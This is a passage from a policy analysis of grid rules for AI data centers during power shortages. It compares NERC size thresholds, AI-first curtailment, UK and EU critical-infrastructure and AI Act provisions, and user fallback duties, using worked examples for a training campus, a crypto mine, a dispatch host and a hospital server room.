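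Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, uses the July 22 event in Virginia to argue that policy has to deal with how data centers operate as well as what they cost. The FBI told a Virginia working group in 2025 that the lack of consistent federal standards for connecting large loads was a vulnerability, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

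Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, sets out what the August drafts would require:

- Owners report their protection settings, the share of the site that is information technology, and its "expected use(s) or behavior(s)", with an update at least every 13 months.
- They follow operating instructions from grid operators, and the people who run the site must be reachable.
- They record what their equipment does during a fault and set up a process for coordinating protection settings.

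Data center owners object mainly to the burden of registration, which is real. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warned developers in April about the work of complying and the "substantial" risk of enforcement by FERC. Staff of SERC, NERC's regional entity for the Southeast, told the Virginia group that newly registered wind and solar owners would have to pay for internal programs, documentation and training. NERC responded by raising the threshold to 50 MW, which spares smaller sites.

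Brinckman's slides estimate that US data centers will have 79,502 MW of load by the end of 2027. A NERC threshold of 50 MW and 100 kV would cover 86 percent of that load but still leave out about 11,300 MW, three times the load that disconnected from the grid on July 22. A threshold of 75 MW would cover 80 percent.

NERC has already lowered a size threshold for wind, solar and battery plants. Its standards used to cover plants above 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 MW) and 100 kV, which made up about 84 percent of total capacity. Smaller plants then contributed to disturbances, and SERC's analysis found that a lower threshold would raise coverage to nearly 98 percent. NERC settled on 20 megavolt-amperes and 60 kV, almost the same figures as in its April draft for data centers, and took three years, from May 2023 to May 2026, to bring the smaller plants in. If clusters of 40 MW data centers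 disconnect together, the 50 MW threshold may fall too.

### Cutting AI first

PJM's rejected plan came closest to making this approach a rule, and Texas has a version that covers any new site of 75 MW or more. Supporters argue that finishing a model's training a day late costs its owner money, while losing heat in a February storm may endanger a family, which, unlike most data centers, usually has no generator.

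A rule that names AI would curtail the wrong work. It would treat training, which can wait, the same as live translation of an emergency call, which can't. It would also spare cryptocurrency mining, which isn't AI, even though mining can stop at any moment without hurting anyone but the miner. A rule that names data centers instead would cover cryptocurrency mines, but also the building that runs a county's dispatch software.

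Supporters can answer that customers should choose for themselves whether to accept interruptions in return for something they want. FERC's June orders support this approach by telling grid operators to offer new transmission services for large loads that can limit their draw when the grid is strained, with control equipment to enforce the limit. A customer who chooses an interruptible service also has less reason to complain of discrimination. PJM lost another source of relief when FERC froze its emergency power auction for data centers about ten days before rejecting PJM's plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News.

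### Protecting AI as critical infrastructure

Britain went furthest toward protecting data centers, at least in name. On September 12, 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, declared them critical national infrastructure, the first addition to that category since 2015. Cook explains in *Data centres given critical national infrastructure status in UK* that the category covers infrastructure whose loss could seriously harm essential public services, emergency systems or national security.

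The designation changed how the government helps data centers. The government planned a dedicated team to watch for threats, with priority access to the security agencies and a role in coordinating with emergency services, according to Capacity Media's *Data centres gain protected status in UK as 'Critical National Infrastructure'*. As an example, the government said it would step in to limit disruption to appointments and operations if a cyberattack hit a data center holding National Health Service data, Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024) reported. Owners gained no right to electricity and at first took on few duties. Paul Williams of the law firm Pinsent Masons said that the designation did not immediately require national security screening of data center deals.

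The duties are to come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* describes the bill as the step that would put the designation into a formal regulatory framework. The bill was then still in the House of Commons, with royal assent expected later in 2026. Regulations and codes of practice would set out the details afterward. As introduced, the bill covers data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself.

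EU law sets different resilience rules for hospitals and data centers. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, each country had until July 17, 2026, to identify the organizations that provide essential services in 11 sectors, including energy and health. Listed organizations must assess their risks, including their dependence on other sectors, and take measures to keep operating or recover. A listed hospital should therefore examine its reliance on a cloud vendor and on that vendor's power supply. Countries also list critical digital infrastructure, but most of the directive's duties do not apply to it. Data centers are covered instead by the cybersecurity directive NIS2, which requires backup management, disaster recovery and crisis planning. Neither directive gives data centers priority for electricity. Each country handles that in its emergency plan for the grid, which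 may name high-priority customers.

The United States has no comparable designation for data centers themselves. Federal policy has long divided critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including healthcare, emergency services, energy and information technology, and a data center may serve all four. At the Virginia meeting, the Department of Homeland Security called data centers critical elements of the country's technological and economic infrastructure, and the FBI warned that a hostile state could use compromised large loads, such as data centers, to destabilize the grid.

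The main objection to full protection is arithmetic. Dominion's zone was drawing about 17,450 MW just before the July 22 event. Suppose that 30 percent of it were critical and the utility held another 25 percent for automatic relays, as in the earlier example. About 7,850 MW could then rotate, and an order to cut 2,000 MW would keep each circuit off a quarter of the time. The two groups of data centers that left that morning have a combined maximum demand of about 6,430 MW. If they were running near it and the utility exempted them all, only

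7,850 − 6,430 = 1,420 MW

would remain, less than the order itself. The utility would have to start cutting critical customers to protect chatbots.

Supporters of protecting data centers could give up the exemption from power cuts and still ask for substantial help. Priority for diesel deliveries, road access for fuel trucks and an early place in the restoration sequence would all help a data center get through a blackout without taking power from a neighborhood during a shortage. Britain's designation is closer to this kind of help than to an exemption.

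### Making users able to work without AI

Hospital emergency planners already work this way. To receive Medicare payment, US hospitals must keep an emergency plan, arrange alternative sources of energy and hold exercises at least twice a year. The rule does not mention AI, but inspectors can ask about it when they check compliance. NERC's white paper on AI in control rooms takes a similar position and leaves operators responsible for every decision.

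A fallback works whatever the cause of the outage. A nurse who knows how to add up a warning score by hand can do so whether the tool stopped because of a hurricane, a software update or a bankrupt vendor. The user is also the only party that knows how long it can go without the tool.

EU lawmakers placed part of the duty on the companies that sell the AI. The AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses as high-risk, including systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch or prioritize police, firefighters or ambulances, or sort emergency patients by urgency. High-risk uses also include safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes safety components narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A program that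 detects a dangerous fault might therefore qualify, while a day-ahead demand forecast probably would not. A tool that only transcribes calls could be exempt under an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and says that redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, may provide this resilience. Because redundancy is optional, a vendor could try to comply with software that shuts down safely and hands the work to a person. The Act does not specify how long a system must run without the grid. People overseeing the system must be able to override or stop it, so a dispatcher should at least know how to work without it.

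These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is August 2, 2028. That group would normally include medical devices, and therefore many sepsis tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the 2024 text, the rules apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities, which include most emergency call centers, must comply by August 2030 regardless.

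US federal guidance on AI in critical infrastructure covers similar ground but is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI or data from outside suppliers. A November 2024 Homeland Security framework divides responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners, government and civil society. CISA's principles for industrial control systems advise plant owners to include AI in their incident response plans. Hospitals can borrow from all three when they write contracts.

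The one serious weakness of placing the duty on users is that they control so little. A rural call center with three people on shift can't audit a data center in another state, and a surge like the one in North Carolina would swamp it even if its staff had rehearsed perfectly. The fairest response is to keep the duty on users and make vendors give them the information they need to carry it out: where the model runs, how long the backup fuel lasts, which outside companies the tool depends on, and how soon customers will hear about a failure.

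### Four sites under the five approaches

A grid might serve a 300 MW campus that trains AI models, a 60 MW cryptocurrency mine, a 40 MW shared data center that hosts a vendor's dispatch software, and a hospital's own server room that draws perhaps 0.2 MW. The first three connect at 115 kV, and the hospital connects through a local line.

| | Training campus | Cryptocurrency mine | Host of dispatch software | Hospital server room |
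|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules for every customer | Large-load terms | Large-load terms | Ordinary terms | Ordinary terms |
| Size and electrical behavior (NERC) | Registers, reports settings, records faults | Same | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI cut first | Loses power early | Spared, because it isn't AI | Early, if the rule covers any building with AI in it | Stays on with the hospital |
| AI or data centers protected | Protected, though its work can wait | Protected if the rule covers all data centers | Protected | Protected as part of the hospital |
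| Duty on the user | None | None | None directly; call centers plan for its loss | Hospital plans for its loss |

NERC's threshold is the easiest to misread. It covers the cryptocurrency mine, whose loss would harm only its owner, but not the data center that a county needs to dispatch ambulances. This is reasonable for NERC's purposes, since 60 MW of mining machines can disturb the grid more than 40 MW of mixed servers. But a state planner or hospital would be wrong to treat the registry as a list of important data centers. The other thresholds sort the sites differently.

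| Rule | Size | Other conditions | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, April draft | 20 MW | 60 kV; at least 1 MW of computing | Campus, mine, dispatch host |
| NERC, August version | 50 MW | 100 kV; mainly information technology | Campus, mine |
| FERC, June orders | 50 MW | Above 69 kV; any commercial or industrial use | Campus, mine |
| MISO proposal | Above 50 MW | 25 MW of information technology for the computational class | Campus, mine |
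| Texas | 75 MW | None on voltage or use | Campus |
| British bill, as introduced | 1 MW (10 MW for a company's own use) | Must count as a data center | Campus, dispatch host, possibly the mine |

NERC's April draft would have covered the dispatch host but done little for the county. The owner would have had to report when its equipment disconnects and how quickly it comes back, but the draft required nothing about fuel or about who depends on the servers. A lower threshold makes the grid safer, which helps every call center a little, but it does not help any particular data center run longer in an outage.

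Protecting the host is a blunt remedy too. Suppose the dispatch software and the machines it needs draw 20 kW. Exempting the building from load shedding would then protect 2,000 times as much load as the county relies on. A local copy of the software at the call center would need

20 kW × 72 hours = 1,440 kWh

to run for three days, or about 100 gallons of diesel at the rate used earlier, plus something for cooling. The vendor would have to offer a local version and the county would have to maintain it, which is the expensive part. But for this site, a duty on the user buys more than any rule about the data center.

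The order is reversed for the training campus. No hospital needs a fallback for it, but the grid needs it to ride through disturbances and shed load in an orderly way. The mine needs the same rules, and is a better candidate for early power cuts than any AI site. None of the grid rules cover the hospital's server room, nor should they, because whether it keeps running depends on the hospital's own generators and drills.

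### Who could check that a workload is critical

Any rule that favors critical work gives vendors an incentive to describe all their customers as critical. Utilities and data center owners often cannot check these claims because they do not see whose work the servers are doing.

NERC's drafts would give grid planners a statement of each site's expected use. Planners need it to model how the site will behave, so "inference" would be an adequate answer, and another body would have to ask whose inference it is. Updates every 13 months would also be too infrequent to track a vendor that can move its servers in an afternoon, and the 40 MW host would not have to report at all.

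A better process would start with the user and ask each party to confirm only what it knows. A state 911 board or health department already knows which call centers and hospitals exist. Each call center or hospital could name the few tools it cannot do without for an hour. The vendor would name the building where each tool runs and its backup site, and the data center's owner would confirm how much power the vendor's servers draw. Adding up the claims would then expose the most obvious exaggerations. If thirty tenants each claim 2 MW as critical in a building that draws 40 MW, the claims total 60 MW. Registrations should expire, as they do for Texas homes with medical devices. A definition produced this way could also settle what "other similar facilities" means in the federal emergency orders.

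Physically separating critical services would make checking even easier. A commentator quoted in Silicon UK's *Government To Classify UK Data Centres As Critical Infrastructure* suggested that data centers might need separate areas for these services, but warned that this could raise costs and make the cloud harder to use efficiently. A 2 MW hall with its own meter and generators could stay on while the utility cut the other 38 MW. It would need about 13,400 gallons of fuel for four days, less than two tanker loads. The disadvantage is that if several counties' dispatch vendors move into the same protected hall, one flood or faulty controller would stop them all.

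A list of the buildings that run emergency services would also interest an attacker. Homeland Security told the Virginia group that data centers attract both nation-states and criminals. Utilities and emergency managers need the list, and probably nobody else does.

### Whether protection weakens the fallback

A call center that believes its vendor will never lose power has less reason to drill. Suppose its AI tools are down for 16 hours a year, 6 because of power shortages and 10 because of software, cooling or network faults. Each hour without a fallback costs the center $5,000 in overtime and delay, and a good fallback costs $60,000 a year to maintain. Without protection, the center compares $60,000 with

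16 × $5,000 = $80,000

and keeps its fallback. Protection that prevents 5 of the 6 hours lowers the second figure to $55,000, and a budget officer may now cancel the drills. The center then faces 11 hours a year with nothing to fall back on, where before it had 16 hours that its staff could handle.

The figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI. The mechanism is plausible because grid priority doesn't protect against other causes of failure, which were behind most of the biggest cloud outages of 2026. However, US hospitals have had priority with their utilities for decades and still keep generators, because codes and accreditors require them. This suggests that priority does little harm when a separate rule requires the fallback.

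A regulator could grant priority only to a service whose users have practiced working without it in the past year. Removing that protection from a small emergency call center that missed its drill would harm callers, so the regulator should penalize someone else. For example, it could require the vendor to pay for the drill as a condition of calling its product critical.
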